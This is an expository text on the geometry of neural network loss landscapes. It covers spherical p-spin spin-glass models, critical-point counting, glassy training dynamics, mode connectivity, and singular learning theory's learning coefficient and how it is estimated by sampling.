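A quadratic bowl describes only one minimum, so it can't explain why training a large network from different random starting points usually gives solutions of similar quality. Researchers turned to spin glasses to explain this. Small networks were much less reliable in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) proposed that a large network has an enormous number of local minima, nearly all of them about equally good. Mathematicians had already proved something similar for one kind of spin glass.

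### The spherical p-spin model

The spins in the earlier example could only be +1 or −1. In the spherical p-spin model, the state σ is a list of N real numbers whose squares add up to N, so it lies on a sphere of radius √N. The energy is

H(σ) = N^(−(p−1)/2) Σ J(i₁,…,i_p) σ(i₁)⋯σ(i_p),

where the sum runs over all choices of p indices and each coupling J is an independent standard Gaussian number. For p = 3 this is a random cubic polynomial. Its value at a typical point is of order √N, but its lowest value is proportional to N, so it is convenient to work with the energy per spin, u = H/N.

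The correlation between the energies at two points depends only on the angle between them, so no region of the sphere is statistically different from any other before the energies are drawn. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2026) treats such models as the canonical smooth random functions in high dimensions, which is a reason to study them unrelated to magnets.

### Counting critical points

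A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. Its index is the number of negative Hessian eigenvalues, which is the number of independent downhill directions, so a nondegenerate minimum has index 0. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, calculated the average number of critical points of each index below a given energy. They used the Kac–Rice formula, which generalises an identity for functions of one variable:

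number of critical points of f = ∫ δ(f′(x)) |f″(x)| dx.

The delta function δ is a spike of unit area. At a critical point, δ(f′) has area 1/|f″|, and multiplying by the factor |f″| brings the area back to 1, so each critical point contributes exactly 1. In higher dimensions, the absolute value of the determinant of the Hessian replaces |f″|.

This turns the count into a problem about random matrices. At a critical point with energy per spin u < 0, the Hessian is a symmetric Gaussian random matrix plus p|u| times the identity. When N is large, the eigenvalues of the Gaussian part follow a semicircular distribution, so those of the Hessian fill the interval

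from p|u| − 2√(p(p−1)) to p|u| + 2√(p(p−1)).

The lower end of the semicircle reaches zero at u = −2√((p−1)/p), which is −1.633 for p = 3. At energies above −1.633, part of the semicircle lies below zero, and a typical critical point has a number of downhill directions proportional to N. Below −1.633, a typical critical point is a minimum.

The lowest energy per spin for p = 3 is about −1.657. With overwhelming probability, all local minima therefore lie in a band 0.024 wide, which is 1.5% of the depth of the deepest minimum. The average number of minima grows as e^(0.0132N), and the average number of all critical points grows as 2^(N/2). With 10,000 spins, that gives about 10⁵⁷ minima among 10¹⁵⁰⁵ critical points.

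Within the band, there are only minima up to an energy of about −1.653 per spin. Above that, saddles with one downhill direction appear, then saddles with two, and so on. A system at the lowest minimum therefore has to climb at least 0.004 per spin to leave. For 10,000 spins, this is a barrier of about 40, and it grows in proportion to the number of spins, N.

Auffinger and colleagues calculated averages, which a few exceptional draws of the couplings could in principle dominate. Subag reports that this doesn't happen in the band, where the ratio of the actual number of critical points to the average tends to 1 for every p ≥ 3. The single threshold is less general. *Gradient descent dynamics in the mixed p-spin spherical model* (2020) explains that if the energy combines terms with different values of p, minima whose spectrum reaches zero occur over a range of energies.

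### From a ReLU network to a p-spin model

Choromanska and colleagues begin with an exact rewriting. Take a ReLU network with one output and H layers of weights. Its output is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, and each path contributes its input value times the H weights along it, provided that every neuron on the path is active:

Y = q Σ X A w⁽¹⁾w⁽²⁾⋯w⁽ᴴ⁾,

where q is a constant and A is 1 for an active path and 0 otherwise. This resembles the p-spin energy with p = H, except that the paths switch on and off as the weights change. Several assumptions remove the remaining differences.

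Under the independence assumptions, each path's input X is an independent Gaussian variable, although in a real network all paths that start at the same pixel have the same input. Each path is also active with the same probability, independently of the inputs, so averaging replaces the activation variable A with a constant.

The redundancy assumption is that a network with far fewer distinct weights would make almost the same predictions. Choromanska and colleagues support it by citing earlier findings that up to 95% of a large network's parameters can be redundant. The uniformity assumption is that the distinct weights are spread so evenly through the network that every ordered product of H of them occurs about equally often. The number of distinct weights is the H-th root of the number of paths, and it becomes the number of spins. A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons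 and one output has 20,100 weights and a million paths, so its spin-glass counterpart has 100 spins.

They then fix the sum of the squared weights, which puts the weights on a sphere, and choose a loss that is linear in the output. The absolute error is linear if the targets are at the extremes of the network's output range. For the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − Y × label), they replace the maximum with a coin toss, independent of Y, between 0 and 1 − Y × label. The Gaussian inputs are symmetric, so the labels drop out and the loss is the p-spin energy plus a constant.

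The paper calls the assumptions "possibly unrealistic". Together they replace the training data with random couplings and leave nothing for the network to learn. Under these assumptions, SGD should descend past the saddles and stop near the threshold, since reaching a much deeper minimum would take exponentially long. Choromanska and colleagues argued that stopping there does little harm, because the global minimum often overfits.

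### The original experiments

To test this picture, they trained 1,000 networks at each of several sizes on images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Each network had one hidden layer, with 25 to 500 neurons in the main comparison. They also ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starting points on simulated spin glasses with 25 to 500 spins. In both cases, the final losses, after rescaling, clustered more tightly as the system grew. After setting every Hessian eigenvalue smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero, they found that at most about 1.5% of the eigenvalues were negative at the solutions they checked. The correlation between training loss and test loss fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden neurons to 0.41 with 500, which supports their view that the lowest possible training loss is not worth pursuing.

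The tightening is real, but it's weak evidence for a spin glass. A network with one hidden layer has H = 2 in the paper's count of layers, so the derivation assigns it the p-spin model with p = 2, which has no band of local minima. Auffinger and colleagues point out that the energy of this model is a quadratic form whose critical points are the eigenvectors of a random matrix. Only the eigenvector with the lowest eigenvalue and its mirror image are minima. The simulated spin glasses reached energies of about −1.6 per spin, which fits p = 3 and lies below the minimum of −1.41 for p = 2, so the experiment compared the networks with a different model from the one the derivation assigns to them. The histograms also show test losses, whereas the theory is about the training loss.

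### Isolated minima and flat ones

In their introduction, Choromanska and colleagues describe the minima of large networks as "highly degenerate, with many eigenvalues of the Hessian near zero". The minima of the p-spin model are different. At the lowest minimum for p = 3, the formula above gives eigenvalues between about 0.07 and 9.87.

The model comes closest to a flat valley at the threshold, where the spectrum starts at zero. Physicists call such minima marginal. Cavagna (2009), in *Supercooled Liquids for Pedestrians*, notes that many eigenvalues there are very small but not precisely zero, so many directions are almost flat. They are still a small share of the total, because the density of a semicircular spectrum falls to zero at its edge. Only about 0.17% of the eigenvalues lie in the lowest 1% of the range, whereas most eigenvalues were near zero in the trained networks of Sagun and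 colleagues.

Counting equations explains the difference. On the sphere, a critical point of the p-spin energy must satisfy N − 1 equations in N − 1 unknowns, which typically have isolated solutions. A network with a single output that fits its training data exactly must satisfy one equation per example, and it may have many more weights than examples. *Theory of Deep Learning IIb* (2018) gives the example of a network with about a million weights and 60,000 training images. If the equations are consistent and independent, the solutions form a set of about 940,000 dimensions. According to *Theory II* (2017), this argument is rigorous only for networks with polynomial activations, and critical points with nonzero loss can still be isolated in such networks. Equation counting therefore does not rule out a spin-glass picture of the landscape above zero loss.

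Rescaling ReLU neurons produces flat directions that exist even with unlimited data, but the derivation loses them. Rescaling a neuron leaves the product of the weights along every path unchanged, so the symmetry holds even when each path has its own random input. The redundancy and uniformity assumptions remove the symmetry by making the same few weights appear everywhere. With p = 3, the energy then contains both w₁³ and w₁²w₂, and no change in w₂ can compensate for rescaling w₁ in both.

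Flat directions also invalidate the method of counting critical points. For the loss (ab − 1)², every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum, so there are infinitely many critical points. In the Kac–Rice formula, an infinite contribution from the delta functions is then multiplied by a determinant of zero. The index is also unreliable. The loss ½(abc − 1)², for three weights multiplied in a row, has a critical point at the origin where the entire Hessian is zero. Its index is 0, as it would be at a minimum, but moving to a = b = c = t for small positive t lowers the loss. Huang and Deng note that sufficiently deep linear networks have saddles without a negative eigenvalue, and that these can be harder for gradient descent to escape.

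### Training compared with the cooling of a glass

Physicists often study a glass by quenching it, which means cooling it suddenly and watching how it relaxes. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, treated training from random weights as a quench. For comparison they used the 3-spin model cooled to a temperature of 0.5, below the value of about 0.61 at which its dynamics become glassy. Besides the loss, they measured how far the M weights move in a time t, starting from a time t_w after the beginning of training:

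Δ(t_w, t_w + t) = (1/M) Σ [wᵢ(t_w + t) − wᵢ(t_w)]².

In equilibrium, the system's displacement between times t_w and t_w + t depends only on t. In a glass it also depends on t_w, because the system moves more and more slowly as time passes, which is called aging. The 3-spin model ages, and its displacement curves have a plateau because the system is temporarily confined to a small region. The model's energy stalls near the threshold, far above the lowest minimum.

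A system can move slowly without crossing barriers. Kurchan and Laloux (1996), in *Phase space geometry and slow dynamics*, explained the slowing of the p-spin model without barrier crossing. In very high dimensions, descent stays near the borders between basins and has fewer and fewer downhill directions, so it approaches the threshold energy without ever settling into a minimum there.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues trained four kinds of network on standard image datasets. They kept the learning rate constant and usually continued training long after the networks had classified every training image correctly. One network had a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons. The others were a fully connected network with about 90,000 weights, a small convolutional network with about 60,000, and the deep image classifier ResNet-18, with about 20 million.

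At first the loss hardly changed. It then fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the networks aged as a glass does. Aging stopped once the loss was close to zero. The displacement curves had no plateau. When divided by the strength of the gradient noise, the curves for different starting times coincided, and over moderate times they grew in proportion to the time elapsed, as they would for a diffusing particle. This suggests that the weights were diffusing along the bottom of the landscape.

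The case against barrier crossing is indirect but fairly strong. A p-spin system with as many variables as these networks would need an exponentially long time to reach the bottom, but the networks reached it in an ordinary training run. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons also aged, even though Freeman and Bruna had proved that a similar architecture has no barriers if its hidden layer is large enough. Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training slows because the number of flat directions increases during the descent. The evidence for diffusion is less clear in the largest networks. ResNet-18 did not train long enough to fully reach the final stage, and the curves matched less closely in deeper versions, perhaps because the noise changed during the measurement.

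They then reduced the hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10. The loss levelled off well above zero, a plateau appeared in the displacement curves, and the network kept aging, much like the 3-spin model. They conjectured that a phase transition separates an easy regime, in which networks have parameters to spare, from a hard, glassy one. Testing one architecture at two sizes can't establish a sharp transition, but it suggests that the spin-glass picture fails because of spare parameters and may describe small networks fairly well.

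### Paths between separately trained solutions

If two solutions lie in separate valleys, every path between them has to cross a barrier. When two networks are trained from different starting points, the loss typically rises steeply along the straight line between their weights. But one can also fix the two endpoints and train the points between them to find a curve with lower loss. Huang and Deng review work that found curves of near-zero loss between separately trained solutions, a phenomenon called mode connectivity.

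A loss barrier on the straight line between two networks is poor evidence that they lie in separate valleys. In *Exploring Loss Landscapes through the Lens of Spin Glass Theory*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) exchanged up to 30 pairs of hidden neurons in a trained network, which leaves its function unchanged. The test loss halfway along the straight line from the original to the rearranged network increased with the number of exchanges. Yet Şimşek and colleagues showed for tanh networks that a few spare neurons can be enough to connect such rearranged copies by a path of constant loss.

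Theorems establish more than the experiments do, but under stronger conditions. Freeman and Bruna showed that in certain networks a path can join two solutions with only a small rise in loss, which shrinks as the network grows. Huang and Deng report a proof by Nguyen that, for deep networks with piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU and sufficiently many parameters, the set of weights with training loss at most c is connected and extends to infinity for every c. This rules out an isolated bowl whose bottom lies above the global minimum, because for c just above the loss at its bottom, the bowl would be a separate piece of the set.

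By contrast, Subag describes how, close enough to the lowest energy of the pure p-spin model, each connected piece of the low-energy set contains exactly one critical point (with high probability, for large N). The deepest minima are also nearly at right angles to one another, apart from mirror images when p is even. This is the clearest contradiction between the p-spin and neural network landscapes, and adjusting energies or temperatures does not remove it.

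Nguyen's theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches the bottom, since a connected landscape can still contain saddles and plateaus. It also concerns the loss on a finite training set and requires a network that is large relative to that set. The GPT-2 run in the previous section used about 40 tokens per parameter, so the theorem probably doesn't cover it, and connectivity in large language models has to be tested by experiment.

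### Random matrices without the p-spin model

A defender of the analogy can give up the p-spin energy and keep the random matrices. They can model the gradient part of the sample Hessian as a sample-covariance random matrix, and the error-weighted part as a random matrix with a semicircular spectrum whose scale grows with the loss. Huang and Deng reproduce spectra from a calculation of this type. At low loss the bulk of the eigenvalues is positive, and as the loss rises the spectrum broadens into a semicircle that includes negative values.

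This keeps the p-spin model's most useful lesson, that critical points with high loss are mostly saddles, and it also allows for degeneracy. With a million weights and 60,000 examples, at least 94% of the covariance part's eigenvalues are zero. But the spectra of real networks depart from the idealised distributions, and we can't tell from the curvatures at a minimum whether a path connects it to another one.

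The numerical evidence for this lesson also has a problem. Researchers often search for critical points by minimising half the squared length of the gradient, ½‖∇L‖². The gradient of this quantity is the Hessian times ∇L, which is zero at critical points but also wherever the Hessian maps a nonzero ∇L to zero. *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions* (Frye, 2020) found that search algorithms often stop at or near these "gradient-flat" points, and concluded that the points in two well-known earlier studies were probably of this kind. If so, those studies did not test the theory's predictions about critical points. Gradient-flat points occur only where the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, so degeneracy causes problems for the numerical tests as well as for the theory.

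### Recent searches for replica symmetry breaking

Other researchers have looked for a different signature of spin glasses. Replicas are independent samples from the same Gibbs distribution, and the similarity of two replicas is measured by their overlap, the average product of corresponding spins. At high temperature all pairs have about the same overlap, but at low temperature the replicas of a spin glass fall into groups, so the overlap takes several values. Physicists call this replica symmetry breaking. In some models the groups contain smaller groups, and the two smallest overlaps among any three replicas are then equal.

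Liao and colleagues searched for such a hierarchy in networks with one hidden layer. They trained up to 200 copies on handwritten digits from different starting points and measured the distance between every pair of solutions. With 256 hidden neurons or fewer, the distances followed a bell curve. With 512 and 1,024 neurons, the distribution had several peaks (five in the larger network), and a clustering algorithm sorted the solutions into visible blocks.

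The peaks show that the training runs ended in distinguishable groups of solutions, but not that barriers separate the groups, because the distance between two solutions doesn't determine the loss between them. The tree is weaker evidence, since hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any data, and Liao and colleagues do not report a test of the relation among three replicas. Distances between raw weights also change when one rescales or exchanges neurons. Their procedure for reducing the effect of exchanges reorders whole solutions and does not match neurons between networks. The groups also appeared with the Adam optimiser but not with SGD. Replica symmetry breaking is a property of the Gibbs distribution, which doesn't depend on the optimiser, so the groups may reflect Adam more than the landscape.

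*A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) measures overlaps in a different system. Li keeps the weights of a trained network fixed, treats its neurons as ±1 spins and uses the weights as couplings. At low temperature, 1,000 sampled spin configurations overlapped much more in trained networks than in random ones. The overlap began to rise only after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, so it captures something those two measures miss, and Li proposes it as a tool for inspecting networks. But this energy depends on the neurons' states with the weights fixed, whereas the loss landscape is a function of the weights. A network could therefore have a rugged energy over neuron states even if the minima of its loss were all connected.

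## Singular learning theory: measuring the volume near the minimum set

Singular learning theory, which Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s, measures the volume of parameter space where the loss is close to its minimum. This volume is well defined whether the minimum set is a point, a smooth valley or several valleys that cross. The bowl and spin-glass models, by contrast, describe a landscape through isolated critical points.

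### The volume law

Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters whose excess loss K(w) is at most ε. As ε goes to zero, V follows the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, or the real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry. Its multiplicity m is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters d. When λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, so almost-optimal parameters remain plentiful.

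Three example losses, each defined for parameters a and b between −1 and 1, show how λ and m arise. For K = a² + b², the region K ≤ ε is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1 and m = 1.

For the crossing valleys a²b², the condition K ≤ ε becomes |ab| ≤ √ε. At a given b, the allowed values of a span a width of 2√ε/|b|, or the full width of the square if |b| is below √ε. Integrating these widths over b gives an area of 4√ε + 2√ε log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithm arises for the same reason as the extra factor of log n in the partition function for this loss.

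The loss K = (y² − x³)² is zero on the curve y² = x³, which has a sharp point, called a cusp, at the origin. Around any other point of the curve, the loss forms an ordinary valley with λ = 1/2. Near the cusp, K is below about ε when |x| is below about ε^(1/6) and |y| is below about ε^(1/4), because x³ and y² are then both smaller than about √ε. The area of this patch is proportional to ε^(1/6 + 1/4) = ε^(5/12), so λ = 5/12 and m = 1 at the cusp. The smallest exponent dominates as ε → 0, so λ = 5/12 for the square as a whole.

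| Loss | λ | m | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Area at ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.0003 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹² |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.0041 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| (y² − x³)² | 5/12 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.0033 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

At ε = 0.0001, the crossing valleys have about 700 times the area of the bowl. The cusp has the lowest λ of the three, but its area doesn't exceed that of the crossing until ε falls to about 10⁻¹⁰. At larger ε, the constant and the logarithm matter more than the difference in exponents.

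*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) expresses the same volume in bits. Specifying a region that fills a fraction V of parameter space takes −log₂ V bits, so halving a small tolerance ε takes about λ more bits when m = 1. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) had already used the description length of a minimum to measure a network's complexity, but they did not account for degeneracy.

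Lau and colleagues apply the volume law to a small ball around one chosen minimum, which gives the local learning coefficient, λ. They prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates alters it. Rescaling a ReLU neuron, which raised the curvature from 4 to about 200 in an earlier example, therefore leaves λ unchanged. However, λ can be the same at minima with different local geometry. For a²b², it is 1/2 everywhere on the axes, including where they cross, and only the multiplicity distinguishes the crossing from the other points.

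### Changing coordinates until the loss is a product

The volume is easy to calculate when the loss is a product of powers. In one variable, if K = u^(2k) and the volume element carries a weight |u|^h, then K ≤ ε when |u| ≤ ε^(1/(2k)). Integrating the weight over this interval gives a volume proportional to ε^((h+1)/(2k)). With several variables, the smallest of their exponents determines the power of ε for small ε, and if more than one variable has that exponent, the volume also gains a logarithmic factor.

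Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic function, meaning one that equals its Taylor series near each point. His theorem, called resolution of singularities, provides a map w = g(u) such that, in each of finitely many patches,

K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d) and φ(g(u)) |g′(u)| = b(u) |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|,

where φ is the prior, b is positive, and the Jacobian |g′(u)| measures how much the map stretches or squeezes volume. The learning coefficient λ is the smallest value of (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ) over all coordinates and patches. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that tie for this value within one patch.

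The crossing a²b² is already a product. Both coordinates have k = 1 and h = 0, so each gives the same exponent, 1/2. For the bowl a² + b², substituting a = u and b = uv gives u²(1 + v²) with Jacobian |u|. The factor 1 + v² is never zero, so it doesn't affect the exponent, which is (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

For the cusp, substituting x = u² and y = u³v gives u¹²(v² − 1)² with Jacobian 2u⁴. The coordinate u contributes (4 + 1)/12 = 5/12. The arms lie at v = ±1, where the loss is quadratic in the distance from the arm, so they contribute 1/2. Similar substitutions cover the remaining directions out of the origin and also give 5/12.

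*Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (Kurumadani, 2024) works through a model that mixes two coins with unknown biases in an unknown proportion. The data come from a single fair coin tossed twice at a time. In suitable coordinates K behaves like x² + y⁴, and the mixing proportion is free. Substituting x = yx′ gives y²(x′² + y²), which is still not a product. Substituting x′ = yx″ then gives y⁴(x″² + 1), with a total Jacobian of y², so the exponent is (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. The other patches give 3/4 or 1, so the smallest exponent is λ = 3/4. A regular model with the same three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

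Because λ is a minimum over all optimal parameters, calculating it at one convenient point gives an upper bound. Kurumadani's formula gives such a bound at many points where the minimum set is smooth. Watanabe also lists rules for combining losses that depend on separate groups of parameters. The learning coefficient of a sum of two such losses is the sum of their coefficients, and the coefficient of their product is the smaller of the two. Mathematicians have used such methods to find λ for mixture models, matrix factorisation and deep linear networks, but a full resolution of the singularities is infeasible for most large networks.

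Symmetry alone lowers λ. Graziani (2026), in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, studied networks with polynomial activations and target functions that no smaller network of the same type can represent. Suppose that, at every parameter that fits the target, small parameter changes can alter the function in as many independent ways as the symmetries allow. Then λ is half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the symmetry group, which agrees with counting stiff directions. At a parameter where small changes can alter the function in fewer independent ways, λ is strictly smaller.

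Targets that a smaller network can represent may lower λ much further. In the network f(x) = b(ax)³, the loss for a target of zero is proportional to a⁶b², so λ = 1/6. For any other target the network can represent, λ = 1/2.

### The free energy and the prediction error

The factor exp(−nK) is tiny unless K is about 1/n or less, so the partition function is roughly proportional to V(1/n). Taking minus the logarithm gives a penalty of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. Watanabe proved that the free energy has this form even when the data are random:

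Fₙ = nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where w₀ is any optimal parameter and O(1) stands for a random term that does not grow with n. A regular model has λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the penalty in the BIC. For the crossing valleys at n = 1,000,000 the penalty is 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3, compared with 13.8 for the bowl.

*A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution and that the parameters lie in a compact (closed and bounded) set whose boundary is given by analytic functions. It also assumes that all optimal parameters w₀ give the same distribution, and that the log-likelihood ratio f(x, w) = log p(x|w₀) − log p(x|w) is analytic in w and has finite moments up to at least the sixth.

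The prior must be a smooth positive function, or the product of such a function and a nonnegative analytic function. The choice of prior can change λ. Jeffreys' prior, which weights parameters by the square root of the determinant of the Fisher matrix, is zero at the singular points. With this prior, λ is at least d/2, so degeneracy no longer reduces the penalty.

The theory also limits the variance of f by requiring that, near the minimum set, the mean of f² is at most a constant times K, the mean of f. Random variation in the sample then changes nK by an amount of order √(nK), which is comparable with nK only where nK is about 1. The condition holds if the model is regular or can represent the true distribution exactly, but it can fail for a singular model that only approximates that distribution. This is a restriction for neural networks, which in practice rarely represent the distribution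 of their data exactly.

The theory holds the number of parameters fixed as the sample size n goes to infinity. Watanabe warns in his review that the thermodynamic limit may not exist for networks with complicated singularities. Tanh networks satisfy the theory's analyticity assumption, but the theory doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks because ReLU has a kink at zero.

The theorem shows why the shape of the population loss matters even though the posterior uses the sample loss. In the two-weight network, sampling noise shifts the best value of ab by about 1/√n, which turns the cross of minima into a hyperbola. But n observations determine ab only to the same precision, so the posterior is too spread out to distinguish the hyperbola from the cross. The shift changes the O(1) term but not λ or m.

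The same coefficient governs prediction. A Bayesian predicts a new observation by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior, and the generalisation error Gₙ is the expected extra loss compared with the true distribution. The free energy is the total loss from predicting each observation from the ones before it, so Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ is the loss on the next observation. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n ≈ λ/n,

E[Gₙ] = λ/n + o(1/n)

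when the model can represent the true distribution. Otherwise the error also includes the mismatch between the truth and the best parameter. These formulas apply to predictions averaged over the posterior. An engineer who trains a network usually ends up with a single parameter setting, for which the error can follow a different law.

### Equipartition with λ in place of half the stiff directions

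Treat K as the energy and write T = 1/(βn) for the temperature. By the volume law, the partition function is proportional to T^λ when m = 1. The average energy is T² times the derivative of log Z with respect to T, so

⟨K⟩ = T² × λ/T = λT.

A bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so its average energy is the usual T/2 per direction. A quartic direction contributes T/4. The crossing valleys have two parameters and no fixed number of stiff directions, but their total average energy is about T/2.

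When m is greater than 1, the logarithm reduces the average to roughly λT − (m − 1)T/log(1/T). As T falls, this correction shrinks only slowly relative to λT. For the crossing valleys on the square, ⟨K⟩/T is 0.41 at T = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 at T = 10⁻⁸, and its limit is 0.5.

The volume law also predicts the distribution of the energy. The volume with energy near ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), and multiplying by exp(−ε/T) gives a gamma distribution with shape λ and scale T. Jules and colleagues fitted gamma distributions to data from their thermal-noise experiment and found shape parameters between about 10 and 30. These act as an effective λ at the temperatures they used, but may differ from the true λ because their cross-entropy loss has no minimum at finite weights.

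The heat capacity is thus λ. *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* instead identifies it with the singular fluctuation ν, which is half the sum of the posterior variances of log p(xᵢ|w) over the training examples. Its proof equates this sum with the variance of the total log-likelihood, which leaves out the covariances between examples. In a regular model that contains the true distribution, the total log-likelihood has variance d/2 at β = 1, while the individual variances add up to d. The singular fluctuation does determine the expected gap between the training and test errors of the Bayesian prediction, which is 2ν/n.

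### How regions of parameter space compete

A landscape may contain several regions with different lowest losses and different learning coefficients. The partition function is the sum of their contributions, and each region k contributes about exp(−nL_k − λ_k log n). The posterior therefore favours the region with the smallest value of

nL_k + λ_k log n.

The loss term grows faster than the penalty, so a region with low loss and large λ eventually beats a simpler region that fits less well.

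Suppose region A has λ = 5, region B has λ = 25, and the lowest loss in A is 0.01 higher than in B. Ignoring constants, the two regions are equally probable when 0.01n = 20 log n, at n ≈ 19,800. A is more probable by a factor of e⁸⁴ with 10,000 observations, and B by a factor of e¹⁸⁸ with 40,000. Near the crossover, about 1,000 more observations shift the odds from 100 to 1 for A to 100 to 1 for B. If B contains the true distribution, chance variation in the sample can move the crossover by around 2,000 observations in either direction.

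Watanabe calls such a jump a phase transition and points out that the region with the lowest free energy need not predict best. In the example, the prediction error is 0.01 + 5/n in A and 25/n in B, so B predicts better once n exceeds 2,000, but the posterior stays in A until n ≈ 19,800. At n = 10,000, its error is therefore 0.0105, compared with 0.0025 in B. The delay occurs because the free energy adds up the losses on all observations so far, so the posterior moves to B only after B's better later predictions have offset its poor early ones.

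If two regions have the same lowest loss, the one with the smaller λ gains posterior weight relative to the other in proportion to n raised to the difference between their λ values. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the posterior therefore concentrates on the solutions that predict best according to the formula λ/n. Levine calls it an open question whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way. A Bayesian phase transition occurs as the amount of data grows, so a sudden change during a training run on a fixed dataset would need a separate explanation.

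### Estimating λ by sampling

The generalised equipartition law suggests a way to measure λ without resolving any singularities: sample parameters at a known temperature and see how far the loss rises. Watanabe proved that at inverse temperature β = β₀/log n, with β₀ fixed, the posterior average of nLₙ is

nLₙ(w₀) + λ/β + a random term of order √(λ/β).

With β₀ = 1 the second term is λ log n, so the average agrees with the free energy to leading order. The higher temperature also makes the rise in nLₙ easier to distinguish from sampling noise. At β = 1/log n the rise is λ log n, which grows faster than the noise, whereas at β = 1 it would be about λ, a constant no larger in order of magnitude than the noise.

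Watanabe tested a version that compares the average loss at two temperatures. The model was a linear network with 6 inputs, 6 outputs and 1 to 6 hidden units, and the true function needed 3 hidden units. The estimates below are averages over 100 datasets of 500 observations each. The third column accounts for the same invertible-matrix symmetry as in an attention head.

| Hidden units | Half the number of parameters | Half after removing symmetries | Exact λ | Average estimate |
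|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 9.93 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.44 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 15 | 14.69 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 16 | 15.74 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | 17 | 16.53 |

The estimates are within 3% of the exact values. Most of the reduction in λ comes from symmetry, and the deeper singularities account for only 1 to 1.5 of it in the networks with spare hidden units. Going from 3 to 6 hidden units doubles the number of parameters but raises λ only from 13.5 to 17. At n = 500, the error calculated as λ/n is 0.034 for the largest network, compared with 0.072 for a regular model with as many parameters.

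For a large network, researchers usually want the coefficient near the solution that training found. Lau and colleagues estimate it as

λ̂(w*) = nβ × [average of Lₙ over the samples − Lₙ(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

A penalty (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² added to the exponent acts like a spring, keeping the samples near the trained parameters w*. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with added Gaussian noise, draws the samples. Each sample takes about as much compute as one step of ordinary SGD.

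The spring affects what the estimator counts. For a quadratic direction with curvature h, the exact contribution to λ̂ is

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

This is close to ½ if h is much larger than γ/(nβ) and close to zero if h is much smaller, so the estimator treats a sufficiently small curvature as zero. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) recommends choosing a spring strength that lets the samples cover the whole minimum without reaching neighbouring minima.

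### Where the sampling fails

Langevin dynamics in discrete steps can diverge on degenerate losses. For K = a⁴, the gradient is 4a³, so with a step size of 0.01, a gradient step from a = 10 goes to −30, and the next goes to 1,050. Any fixed step size diverges if the sampler is far enough from the minimum, whereas on a quadratic loss, a step size that is stable near the minimum is stable everywhere. The added noise will eventually carry the sampler that far.

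Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, review the known convergence guarantees and find that they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. A deep linear network with N layers violates this assumption when N is greater than 1, because its loss is a polynomial of degree 2N. Hitchcock and Hoogland also acknowledge that the Gaussian spring departs from Watanabe's theorem, which requires a compact set of parameters.

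Because theory does not guarantee that samplers are accurate here, one study tested five of them on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi has derived the exact λ. The models had up to about 100 million parameters. The best sampler was a version of Langevin dynamics that adapts the step size to each parameter, as the RMSProp optimiser does. The study concludes that sampling recovers real local information, though theory does not yet explain why. This is good evidence for deep linear networks, but nobody has exact values of λ for transformers to run the same test.

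Settings used in practice can be far from those in the theorem. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used nβ = 30, chosen by trying a range of settings. The formula β = 1/log n would give this value for a dataset of about 150 examples. By the definition of the estimator, the sampled parameters then have an average loss λ̂/30 above the trained network's, so an estimate of 60 would mean an average loss 2 higher.

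In the same study, chain length probably limited the sampled region more than the spring did. The study ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps with a step size of 0.00005 and γ = 0.01. Under the standard update, a sampler in a perfectly flat direction would typically move 0.45 over one chain, whereas the spring alone would allow a spread of 10. Directions with curvature below about 0.3 would not have time to reach equilibrium, although the spring would allow the estimator to count curvatures down to about 0.0003.

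*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a different estimate of local volume, partly because equilibration is slow. This estimate needs a small number of samples instead of many passes through the data.

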